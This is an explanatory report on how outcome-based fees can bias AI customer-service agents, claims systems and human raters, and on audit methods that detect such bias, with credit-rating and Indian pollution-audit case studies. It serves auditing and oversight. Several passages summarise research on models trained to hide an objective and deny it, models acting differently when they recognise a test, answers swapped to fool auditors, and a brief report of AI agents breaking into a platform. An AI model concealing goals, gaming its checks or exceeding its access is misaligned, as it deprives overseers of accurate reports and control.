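Intercom's billing rules for Fin matter as much as the price. Intercom sensibly doesn't charge if Fin's last message was a question and the customer never replied. But according to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a client may still pay when a customer has asked for a person, if Fin is set to collect information first and the customer leaves without providing it. A reply from the client's own staff doesn't cancel the charge either. Intercom had wrongly told clients that it did, and corrected itself after a customer, bosbeest,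 complained on its forum in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*.

Fin also hands customers to a person when it detects frustration, and Intercom earns nothing from those conversations. If Fin missed the signs and the customer left, Intercom would collect $0.99. The threshold for detecting frustration therefore affects Intercom's income. There is no sign that Intercom has set it with that in mind, but a client has no easy way to check.

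### When the vendor's AI does the counting

Zendesk, another maker of customer service software, has a language model check each conversation 72 hours after the customer's last message. If the model classifies the request as satisfactorily resolved, Zendesk counts a "verified" resolution and charges for it. Otherwise, Zendesk counts the conversation as "contained" and doesn't charge.

Zendesk introduced these two categories in May 2026, but under its 2024 pricing, AI already evaluated chatbot conversations after 72 hours of silence. An automatic reply to certain kinds of request, however, counted as a resolution if nobody answered it for 72 hours. In a discussion on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024), one client with 14 support staff reported about 1,300 resolutions in a month and complained that many were false. *Resolution is the only customer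 service outcome that matters* (Marshall, 2025), by a Zendesk executive, criticized rivals for counting abandoned chats as successes. Zendesk continued to charge for its own automatic replies until May 2026.

An AI check that reads the conversation can detect that an answer missed the question, but not whether a promised refund arrived, because that happens after the conversation ends. *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice*, from the newsletter The Pricing Conundrum, gives the example of a shopper who gives up on a return and buys their next sofa from a competitor. That shopper's conversation looks finished and can pass the check.

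Zendesk describes the second model as independent confirmation. It is separate from the agent that answered the customer, but it belongs to Zendesk, which sends the bill. Suppose 210 of 300 silent customers got what they needed and 90 didn't. A strict judge might pass 190 of the successes and 10 of the failures, while a lenient one passes 205 and 50. At $1.50 per pass, the lenient judge brings in another $82.50, and 40 of the 55 extra charges are for failures. If the vendor also trains its agent on the judge's verdicts, the agent will learn to write conversations that look resolved.

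Zendesk gives up revenue by not billing for contained conversations, which counts in its favor. But it now includes them in the resolution rate it shows clients, according to its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). A client with 500 verified and 100 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations would see its rate rise from 50 to 60 percent, even though no more customers were helped.

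The evidence here is about AI systems, but it comes from billing rules and clients' complaints, not measurements of errors. No vendor seems to have published how many customers who stopped replying still had their problem.

### When the vendor and the client want the same thing

Vendors argue that they earn money only when their product works. Sierra, which builds AI agents for large companies, says, "Our incentives are aligned." Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, told Stripe that the company now carries much of the risk because it loses revenue if its AI agent, Fin, performs badly.

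Some alternatives to charging per resolution are worse. HubSpot used to charge $1 for each conversation its AI customer service agent handled, so a useless answer earned as much as a good one. In April 2026, it switched to $0.50 for each conversation the agent resolved. Charging per resolution gives a vendor an immediate reason to fix bad answers, as long as they don't count as resolutions.

That condition is easiest to meet for simple requests where the client can see the result in its own records, such as whether a customer logged in after a password reset. Analysts quoted by TechTarget recommend the pricing for such repetitive work and advise clients to get in writing how a customer's silence will be counted. For harder problems, a client could check whether the customer contacted it again by phone or email. Mitchell notes that many contact centers wait 30 days before they consider a case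 resolved, compared with three days for Zendesk and one for Intercom.

Even an accurate count of billable results protects only the client. A shop may save money when a customer gives up on a refund, so the shop and its vendor can both gain when the agent fails the customer. Sierra's examples of billable results include a "saved cancellation", in which a customer who wanted to leave stays. The client can verify that the customer stayed, but the vendor earns its fee when its agent gets the customer to drop the request.

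## How could an auditor detect answers tilted toward the fee?

A high approval rate is weak evidence that the fee has tilted the answers. Suppose an operator approves 75 percent of claims at one relief fund, where 75 percent are valid, and 40 percent at another, where only 20 percent are valid. At least half of the approvals at the second fund are wrong, even though its approval rate is lower. An auditor therefore has to compare the answers with something the fee couldn't have influenced. Some comparisons need only the case files, while others need the model and its training records.

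### Judging the cases again

In a blind re-review, independent reviewers decide a random sample of cases again without knowing the system's answer or the fee. The sample has to include both approvals and refusals so the auditor can compare wrong yeses with wrong noes.

Suppose the reviewers find 60 errors in 1,000 cases, 48 of which favor the operator. If errors were equally likely to go either way, about 30 would favor the operator, with a standard deviation of 3.9 (half the square root of 60). The actual count is about 4.6 standard deviations higher, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about three times in a million. An auditor who checked only the accuracy rate would miss the problem, since a system with 30 errors in each direction would also be right 94 percent of the time.

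An even split of errors isn't always the right baseline, though. When the fund wanted a threshold of 30 percent, the calibrated system in the earlier example made 300 wrong approvals and 50 wrong refusals, so 86 percent of its errors favored the operator even though it was doing what the fund wanted. The mix of cases also affects the split. If 900 of 1,000 claims are invalid and a system gets 5 percent of each kind wrong, it makes 45 wrong approvals and only 5 wrong refusals.

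The reviewers' own mistakes can produce the same pattern. If a system correctly approves 800 cases and correctly refuses 200, reviewers who misjudge 6 percent of cases at random will report 48 wrong approvals and 12 wrong refusals, the same split that looked suspicious above. The auditor therefore has to measure how often reviewers disagree. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, describes a procedure for this in New York's high school exit exams. Two teachers rated each essay independently on a four-point scale, and a third read it if their ratings were more than a point apart.

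The best baseline is probably the record of a similar operator that handles similar cases for a flat fee. If 70 percent of that operator's errors are wrong approvals, an auditor would expect about 42 wrong approvals in 60 errors. A count of 48 is only 1.7 standard deviations above that, which is weak evidence of a tilt. If no such operator exists, the payer can at least state in the contract how much worse one kind of error is than the other, so that nobody picks a convenient baseline after seeing the results.

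Re-review also depends on accurate files. A reviewer who trusted the problem lists DxID used would have confirmed many of its diagnoses. As with the hospital bills in the earlier example, the auditor should sample the cases the operator never opened.

### Checking scores against what happened later

An auditor who can see the scores can test their calibration using outcomes that the operator didn't label. Suppose investigators follow up 400 claims scored at about 60 percent. The number of valid claims should be 240, give or take 10. If only 200 are valid, the scores in that group are about 10 points too high.

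Calibration can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the fee. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from breast imaging. Developers build a model at a clinic where 90 percent of the relevant scans are "probably benign" and 10 percent are mildly suspicious. A second clinic uses the same model unchanged, but its proportions are 60 and 40 percent. If the model gives a scan there a 70 percent chance of being in the "probably benign" group, the correct figure is only 28 percent. An auditor should check whether the mix of cases has changed before blaming a fee.

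A good calibration result can be just as misleading. Humpherys and Jones point out that a model that gives everyone the average probability is perfectly calibrated. In the relief fund, where half the claims are valid, such a model would score every claim at 50 percent. If the fund approved scores of 50 percent or more, it would pay all 1,000 claims. The auditor should also measure how well the scores separate valid claims from invalid ones, and check the threshold.

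The tilt can also enter when the software turns its scores into an answer. In another of their hypothetical examples, a patient has chest pain, and the software gives acid reflux a probability of 52 percent and three dangerous causes a combined 30 percent. If the software passes on only the most likely diagnosis, the next system assumes reflux and puts the risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days at 0.1 percent. Weighing all the possible causes gives a risk of 5.6 percent.

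Humpherys and Jones write about insurance coverage, not fees, but a reviewer paid for refusals could use the same shortcut to deny a scan, even if every probability were well calibrated. To catch this, an auditor would have to find out what happened to the patients the software labeled as reflux cases. The known risk for people who really have reflux would be the wrong comparison, because the labeled group includes the missed heart attacks.

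### Scores that pile up just past the line

If nobody interferes with the scores, about as many should fall just above the threshold as just below it. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent, and 100 claims score between 48 and 50 while 180 score between 50 and 52. An even split would put 140 in each band, and chance would rarely move the count by more than about 16. Such an excess just above the threshold, called bunching, suggests that someone has moved individual cases above it.

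Dee and colleagues found severe bunching in New York's exit exams, where the important cutoffs were 55 and 65 points out of 100. Teachers graded exams from their own school. Between 2004 and 2010, they inflated more than 40 percent of the core-subject scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a cutoff. These inflated scores made up about 6 percent of all tests.

The state had made manipulation easier by requiring teachers to rescore math and science exams that first scored between 60 and 64. When the state ended this rescoring in 2011, manipulation fell by about 80 percent. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading. An operator that has staff recheck only narrow refusals creates the same opportunity.

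Bunching doesn't reveal anyone's motive. School ratings and performance pay couldn't explain the inflated scores, and Dee and colleagues think teachers mainly wanted to help students avoid the consequences of failing. Sympathetic staff in a claims office could produce the same pattern as a fee. Some spikes are also harmless. The state's charts for converting exam points to the 100-point scale made some scores impossible and others unusually common, so the researchers had to correct for this. They also used only each student's first attempt, because retakes pile up above a pass mark. An auditor of a scoring system would likewise need a log of every attempt, since some loan officers have re-entered applications until they passed.

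A second example comes from Colombia, where a poverty score from 0 to 100 decided who received subsidized health insurance. Urban families qualified with a score of 47 or less. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) reports that local officials learned the formula some time after July 1997, and that a sharp break then appeared in the scores exactly at 47. Household surveys from the same period, in which nobody had a reason to lower a family's score, showed no such break. The surveys gave the researchers a baseline without the incentive, and an auditor checking whether a fee has tilted answers needs the same kind of baseline.

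Camacho and Conover also recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched, so whoever manipulated the system had mostly changed the answers rather than the final score. In some places, unusually many families had almost identical answers in the same month, and 97 percent of those families scored below 47. An auditor could run both checks on an AI system's stored inputs. Neither would reveal a lower threshold or a fixed number of points added to every score, because these changes leave the distribution smooth.

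Human overrides can also tilt answers toward the fee. If a system returns 600 yeses and 400 noes, and staff then change 40 of the noes and 6 of the yeses, they have reversed 10 percent of the noes and 1 percent of the yeses. Their judgments may be biased, or they may have checked 200 noes and 30 yeses and reversed a fifth of each. In the second case, every judgment could be fair, and the tilt would come from which cases they chose to check. To tell the difference, the auditor needs a log of every case staff opened, including those they left unchanged. A blind re-review of the changed cases would then show whether the model had been too strict.

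### When the fee changes

An auditor can treat a change in the fee as a natural experiment. Suppose client A switches from a flat fee to $100 per approval, and its approval rate rises from 50 to 58 percent. Over the same period, the rate rises from 50 to 53 percent at client B, which has similar claims and keeps its flat fee. Subtracting B's increase from A's leaves 5 points that the new fee might explain. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison.

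Dee and colleagues used the same method to measure how inflated exam scores affected students. Having a score pushed over a cutoff raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, so wrongly approving people can harm some of them.

The comparison works only if the fee is the main thing that changed, but a new contract often brings new software or a different kind of claim. If the operator uses one model for all its clients, a fee from client A could also raise approvals at client B, and the subtraction would then remove the effect the auditor was looking for. The auditor may also have nobody to compare with, as in the WISeR pilot.

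A payer with many offices could avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which offices start on which fee. It would still have to re-review the additional approvals, because an operator that earned more from each yes might have worked harder to find missing documents for valid claims. In that case, the 5 points would be an improvement.

### Running the same case twice

An auditor who can run the system can test the fee's effect with a paired replay. The auditor submits each case once with the usual prompt and once with only the mention of the fee removed, then counts the answers that change.

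The standard analysis is McNemar's test, from 1947, which counts only the cases whose answer changed. If mentioning the fee made no difference, the answers should flip in either direction equally often, like coin tosses. Six flips toward yes and none toward no would be fairly good evidence of a tilt, since six tosses all land on the same side only about 3 percent of the time. Five flips toward yes and none toward no would miss the usual 5 percent standard, since five tosses all land on the same side about 6 percent of the time.

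A third run could reverse the fee, so that the operator earns $100 for each refusal. If approvals rise when the operator is paid for approvals and fall when it is paid for refusals, the fee is probably influencing the model's decisions. If approvals rise in both cases, the model may be reacting to business language in general.

Liu built TourMart, the travel simulation, to turn paired replay into a standard audit for travel sites. One AI model, told to maximize commission, played a booking site's agent and wrote a message recommending a travel package. The comparison message was a template listing only the package, its price, the commission rate and any extras. A second model played the traveler and rated the offer for fit, trust, risk and urgency. A fixed formula then combined these ratings with the package's value and price to determine whether the traveler accepted.

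Across 143 pairs, the simulated travelers accepted 56.6 percent of the offers with the sales message and 49.0 percent with the template, a difference of 7.69 percentage points (11 of 143). Twelve accepted only after the sales message, and one accepted only after the template. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.3 percent of the time (p = 0.003).

When a different model played the traveler, all five flips went toward the sales message. The difference was 3.50 points, but five flips are too few to confirm it. Liu then extended the test to 270 pairs and got eight flips, all toward the sales message. The estimated difference fell slightly, to 2.96 points, but was now statistically significant (p = 0.008).

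These numbers don't measure how often a real booking site misleads customers. No people took part, and Liu chose the formula that turned ratings into decisions. The pairs also came only from close calls, where a message could change the outcome. If close calls made up a tenth of all sessions and the message changed nothing in the others, the effect across all sessions would be under 0.8 percentage points. Liu suggests that a company could report the result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 paired sessions, which a board might easily misread as applying to all sessions.

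The design has other weaknesses, so TourMart is more useful as a worked example of the procedure than as evidence about travel sites. The two messages differed in length and style as well as in purpose, so friendly prose of any kind may have produced part of the effect. A fairer comparison would have used the same agent with orders to serve the traveler, which the simulation included but the replay didn't. The commission-seeking agent also refused or hedged in 55.9 percent of its messages, far above the 20 percent limit that Liu had set for a usable agent. Because each pair kept the package fixed, the audit couldn't detect whether an agent had recommended a more expensive hotel in the first place.

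An auditor using paired replay also has to allow for random variation in language models' answers. In tests reported in *Exact on Paper* (2026), sending the same questions in a different order changed whether the answer was correct for about 0.3 percent of general knowledge questions and 6 percent of difficult math problems. The effect disappeared with software that keeps each calculation independent of the other requests in the same batch.

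*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes a test that sent the same 50 questions twice to five specialized decision models. Four made the same decisions both times, and the fifth changed 4 percent of its decisions.

Random changes in the model's answers between runs go in both directions, so on average they don't create a tilt, but they can hide one. An auditor should therefore first run every case twice with nothing changed and record how often the answers differ. A more serious limit is that paired replay, which compares runs with and without some of the text, can only reveal the effect of the text removed. If the fee has already influenced the training data, the model will lean toward yes in both runs.

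### How many cases an audit needs

A tilt of 2 percentage points is small enough to overlook, but on 100,000 claims it adds 2,000 approvals and $200,000 in fees. The number of cases an auditor needs to detect it depends mostly on how many answers differ for other reasons. For paired replay and re-review, a good approximation is:

n ≈ 7.85 × D / t²

Here t is the tilt and D is the share of cases in which the two answers disagree. With the constant 7.85, the auditor has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real tilt at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the fee causes every disagreement, D and t are both 0.02, and about 400 pairs are enough. The table applies the same standard to other comparisons.

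| Comparison | Cases needed to detect a 2-point tilt |
|---|---|
| Paired replay, no random flips | 400 pairs |
| Paired replay, random flips in 6% of pairs | 1,600 pairs |
| Blind re-review, errors in 6% of cases, even baseline | 1,200 |
| Approval rates of two separate groups, near 50% | 9,800 in each group |

Comparing separate groups takes so many cases because answers vary between claims for many legitimate reasons. If reviewing a claim costs $50, the blind re-review would cost $60,000, less than a third of the extra fees on 100,000 claims.

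An auditor who concentrates on doubtful cases needs far fewer pairs. If the whole 2-point tilt comes from a fifth of the claims, the tilt among those claims is 10 points, and about 80 pairs would be enough to detect it when there are no random flips. The auditor then has to divide the result by five to get the tilt across all claims, an adjustment that was not made to the 7.69-point figure.

For comparisons like these, testing more cases usually helps an auditor more than access to the model's internal calculations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small AI auditors to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. When the auditor was large enough, more queries cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to those calculations cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The averages depend on the model's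 outputs, so the outputs already contain most of what the auditor needs.

### Looking inside the system

Some of the most useful internal evidence is in the operator's ordinary records. An auditor can read the prompt for any mention of a fee and have independent reviewers judge a sample of the training labels. The version history can also show whether revenue influenced which models were released. Suppose the operator chose each release from ten equally accurate candidates. If revenue played no part, the candidate that earned the most would be chosen one time in ten, and the probability of choosing it four times in a row would be 1 in 10,000.

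The auditor also has to be sure that the answers come from the system in use. Using small artificial models, Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer who answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different case. An auditor who saw only yes or no did no better than chance at spotting the swap, however many queries it made. Access to the scores and internal calculations helped, but detection remained far from perfect. With a real system, the auditor could rerun a sample of logged decisions and check that the answers match.

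An auditor can't rely on a model's explanation of its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions for influences the models didn't mention. An AI model read 30 sample applications and suggested features that might affect the answer. The researchers then made two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and applied McNemar's test to between 766 and 2,500 applications per feature. Because they were testing many features, they required stronger evidence for each one.

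In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants who belonged to a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision flipped. In the rest, it interpreted the same debts and income differently. Gemma 3 27B favored formally written applications by 4.4 points. To test their method, the researchers put hidden instructions in a model's system prompt to favor or disfavor certain features, and told it not to reveal them. The method detected 85 percent of these biases and always got the direction right.

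That result is promising for audits of fees, since a hidden instruction to approve profitable cases would work in much the same way. But the automatic suggestions come only from the applications, which normally contain no information about the operator's contract. The auditor would have to add the relevant features by hand, such as the size of the claim when the fee is a percentage, or the name of a partner that pays commission.

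Goals learned in training are harder to find. Goyal and colleagues recount a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues in which a team with the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, but a team limited to the ordinary interface did not. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger successor with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and to deny it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

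The investigator made at least one correct guess in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent without access to the model's internals, by having another AI generate many text fragments for the model to continue. It succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it, but helped much less with models that had learned it from examples. A claims model trained on past decisions also learns from examples, so the tool would probably help less there too. But an auditor checking for a tilt toward the fee already knows which way the answers would lean, whereas the investigator had to guess among unlimited possibilities.

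If an operator has fine-tuned a public model, the auditor can compare it with the original. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, secretly trained a small Llama model to prefer the soft drink Fanta. They then attached a small add-on to the original model and trained the add-on to imitate the altered model on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The add-on was too small to copy every difference, so it mainly copied and exaggerated the most consistent one. An AI auditor identified the preference in 33 percent of sessions before this treatment and in all of them afterward.

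For a hidden preference for owls, the rate rose from 37 to 70 percent. Larger add-ons didn't work nearly as well. The researchers had planted the preferences with a technique closely related to their detection method. That probably helped, although they report similar results in some other settings. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a model that decides claims or loans.

Equal answers today also don't guarantee equal answers after the next update. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave language models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name suggested a Black or a white person. The approval rates were the same, but inside the model the difference between the two groups grew from layer to layer. Artificially strengthening that difference in the middle layers reversed nearly all of certain decisions.

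This intervention shows what the stored information could do, rather than what it normally does. But the two researchers, who work at the Bank of England, also had an AI rewrite the prompt until the model discriminated, without explicitly asking for a biased outcome. An operator tuning its prompt for revenue could in principle bring out a tilt that an earlier audit missed, so paired replay is worth repeating after every change to the prompt or model.

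Auditors rarely get this much access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. A fund that wants more access from its operator should probably put it in the contract before work starts.

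### Test cases and live cases

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model that recognizes a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could use the internal activity of each of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance.

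Recognizing a test doesn't always change a model's answer. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites 2025 work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a difference of more than 1 percent in only five of 25 models. Developers can also check how artificial their tests look. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model remarked, in safety evaluations and in real use, that it was being tested. The rates were similar except on one set of deliberately manipulative prompts, though the developers note that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

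An auditor also has practical reasons to use cases from the live system. Testing a copy of the model leaves out the staff who override its answers and the software that resubmits refused claims. Invented cases tend to be clearer than real ones, so they can miss a tilt that appears mainly in doubtful cases. An auditor can avoid both problems by drawing closed cases at random from the operator's log, re-reviewing the answers that took effect, and then replaying copies of the same files.

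No single test covers every route by which a fee can reach the answers:

| Test | Access needed | Routes it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind re-review | Files and final answers | Any route that produces wrong answers, including a lowered threshold | Which route it was |
| Calibration against independent outcomes | Scores and later outcomes | Scores inflated by training labels or the reward | A lowered threshold |
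| Bunching | All scores and attempts | Repeated scoring, edited inputs, a reward for crossing the line | The same shift in every score |
| Direction of overrides | Log of human checks | Staff who mainly reverse or recheck refusals | Anything inside the model |
| Change in the fee | Answers under different contracts | Any route that responds to the new fee | A tilt in a model that all clients share |
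| Paired replay | Ability to run the system | A fee or goal in the prompt or file | A tilt learned in training |
| Internal records and model access | Prompts, labels, versions, weights | Tainted labels, a biased reward, choosing versions by revenue | Records or versions the operator withholds |

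## What do credit ratings and pollution audits show about the problem and its repair?

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, from AAA for the safest down to C. They sold these grades to investors until around 1970, when they switched to issuer-pays, where the seller of a bond pays the agency that rates it. Almost the whole industry still works this way, according to *Credit Ratings* (2024). The research on ratings and on pollution audits in India predates today's AI systems, but it can answer questions that the AI cases leave open, because researchers could compare the paid judgments with independent ones. In India, they also tested a repair.

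A bond's seller wants a high rating because investors accept less interest on a safer bond. According to the US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the rating agency S&P calculated in 2007 that 0.04 percent of the mortgage bonds it had first rated AAA had defaulted, compared with 1.09 percent of those it had first rated BBB.

The credit ratings that failed worst in the 2008 financial crisis were those of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of loans and bonds whose income the seller divides into slices. Losses hit the bottom slice first, so the top slice can be much safer than the loans. A rating agency's model estimated how much of the pool would default in the kind of rare disaster that AAA bonds should survive. If the estimate was 35 percent, the top 65 percent of the pool could be rated AAA.

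A larger AAA slice was worth a lot of money to the seller. Suppose AAA slices pay 5 percent interest and the slices below them pay 7 percent. If the agency lets the seller move $50 million from the lower slices into the AAA slice, the seller saves $1 million a year. A seller who disliked an agency's view could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. The agency therefore earned its full fee only if the seller accepted its grade, an arrangement close to a contingency fee.

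### The agency's model and the grade it gave

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the output of one leading agency's model with the ratings the agency gave to 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The difference between the two is an adjustment, a kind of human override. In an earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009) reported that 84 percent of these adjustments made the AAA slice larger. On average, the adjustments added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA slice's share of the pool.

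The agency's adjustments raised the AAA share most for the weakest pools. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model, that share was 42.6 percent, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth with the largest share, it added almost nothing. Neither the experience of the CDO's manager nor extra protections such as insurance explained the adjustments.

The analysts' one-sided overrides could mean that they were biased or that they knew something the model left out. If they did know something, CDOs with large adjustments should have held up as well as the others, but the agency later downgraded them more severely.

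The agency also used a looser threshold than its own standard. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default-rate standard for AA, the next grade down. The published paper concludes that, after allowing for both problems, the AAA slices had on average only the protection expected of BBB. The draft put the resulting overvaluation at about $94 million per CDO, or $86 billion in total.

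S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that virtually no one had anticipated the collapse, and that regulators had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang accept that a search of more than two million emails found little beyond a few embarrassing ones. An unforeseen crash is a good explanation for why the model itself was too optimistic, but a weaker one for why the pools with the largest upward adjustments did worse. Those pools may also have held more of the loans that the crash hit hardest, however.

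*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) addresses part of this objection by comparing two departments of the same agency. The ratings staff graded new CDOs and also had to bring in business. The surveillance staff used the same model to monitor the CDOs after the sale.

For 355 CDOs, the surveillance staff first reported within 180 days of the original grade. Their estimate of the loans' tendency to default together was 14.9 percent higher, on the agency's measure, than the one used for the original grade. They judged the loans at least one grade step worse in 36.8 percent of the CDOs and better in only 9.9 percent. Griffin and Tang found the same gap in pools that were already complete and in CDOs issued before 2007, so neither new loans nor the crash easily explains it.

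CDOs with a larger gap were also more likely to be downgraded later, which suggests that the surveillance staff were right. By the staff's figures, 19.7 percent of the CDOs had at least one AAA slice that failed the agency's main test, but the agency seems to have kept those AAA ratings.

### Picking the kindest agency, or becoming it

Credit ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies estimate that 60, 65 and 70 percent of a pool deserves a AAA rating, and the right answer is 65. A seller who asks all three and uses only the highest estimate gets 70. This is called rating shopping, and an operator does the same when it chooses the most lenient of several equally accurate models. In rating catering, the agency that estimated 60 raises its estimate to 70 to keep the client.

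The two problems need different remedies. If sellers had to publish every grade they sought, investors could see when a seller had shopped around. Publication wouldn't reveal catering, because all three agencies would report 70.

Some evidence suggests that sellers shopped for grades. In *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Benmelech and Dlugosz found that slices graded by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if the seller had received a worse grade from another agency and hidden it. They cautioned that shopping may not explain the collapse, because most slices had two or three grades.

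*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) used data that ran further into the crisis and found the opposite pattern. AAA slices graded by both S&P and its main rival, Moody's, defaulted more often than slices graded by only one of them. If issuers had only been shopping for the best grade, slices with two AAA grades should have defaulted less often.

Moody's and S&P's assumed default probabilities for 716 CDOs differed by 30.3 percent on average, yet the two agencies nearly always agreed on which slices deserved AAA. When Moody's model allowed an AAA slice 10 percent larger than S&P's model did, S&P enlarged its AAA slice by about 7 percent. In the reverse case, Moody's enlarged its slice by 3.5 percent. These adjustments predicted later downgrades, so they probably didn't reflect better information.

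Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal, and that the banker then got the two AAA ratings he wanted by bringing in another agency. As Griffin and colleagues point out, an agency adjusts its ratings to please clients only because they can go to a competitor.

Competition helps only if the customer wants accuracy. Griffin and colleagues cite work finding that competition from Fitch, a third issuer-paid agency, lowered the quality of S&P's and Moody's corporate ratings, and a study in which competition from Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, improved S&P's ratings. A hospital choosing coding software is in the same position as an issuer choosing a rating agency, because the insurer pays for any mistake in the hospital's favor.

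### Investor-paid ratings and the reforms after 2008

Griffin and colleagues cite other studies that found issuer-paid ratings less accurate and slower to change than investor-paid ones. Better analysts at the investor-paid agency could explain that difference. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, which a difference in skill wouldn't explain.

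Under the investor-pays model, investors who don't subscribe can't see the grades. The model also wouldn't help the relief fund, because the fund already pays for the answers it relies on, and the conflict comes from paying per approval.

The first reform after the crash was a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general under which the rating agencies would charge for their work upfront. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then called for disclosure of the ratings that sellers had sought, and removed the agencies' traditional protection from lawsuits over faulty ratings. According to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the agencies, has in effect restored that protection. The SEC's public reports also don't name the agencies that break its rules.

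Rating agencies seem to have kept catering to issuers after the reforms. *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?* (Griffin and Nickerson, 2020) cites a study of commercial mortgage bonds from 2009 to 2014 in which agencies new to that market gave higher ratings. It also cites a study that found S&P raised its ratings on some of these bonds in 2012 to win back market share.

Griffin and Nickerson studied pools of company loans during the pandemic. Between March and August 2020, S&P and Moody's downgraded about 25 percent of the loans but only about 2 percent of the slices built on them. By August, 8 percent of the AAA slices no longer met S&P's modeling criteria, and S&P had downgraded none of them.

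The two researchers couldn't say why. An agency might reasonably wait to see whether a sudden shock passes, so this is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest than the CDO studies. Pool managers also caused part of the gap by swapping in loans that looked safer under the agencies' formulas. These studies suggest that disclosure and the threat of lawsuits aren't enough while the seller still chooses the agency, though none of them shows what ratings would have been like without the reforms.

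### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the air and water.

The system already had strict rules on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

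Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have an audit from a private firm. They chose about half at random for the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
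- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, typically within two weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited plants under the old system, and the auditors there didn't know about these checks. The researchers could then compare both groups of auditors with an independent measurement:

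| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| False passes, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

False passes fell by about 80 percent. The bunching below the limit shrank but didn't disappear, so some auditors probably still adjusted their readings. The improvement also appeared within audit firms that worked under both systems at once, so it didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

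About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants' average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor whose readings nobody checks can collect a generous flat fee and still take a bribe. And if plants still choose their auditors, an auditor may risk the occasional check because a reputation for leniency brings in business.

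An AI operator's answers are harder to check than a pollution auditor's readings. A college could check those readings by measuring the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can measure whether a claimant told the truth.

### Fees, assignment and a common fund

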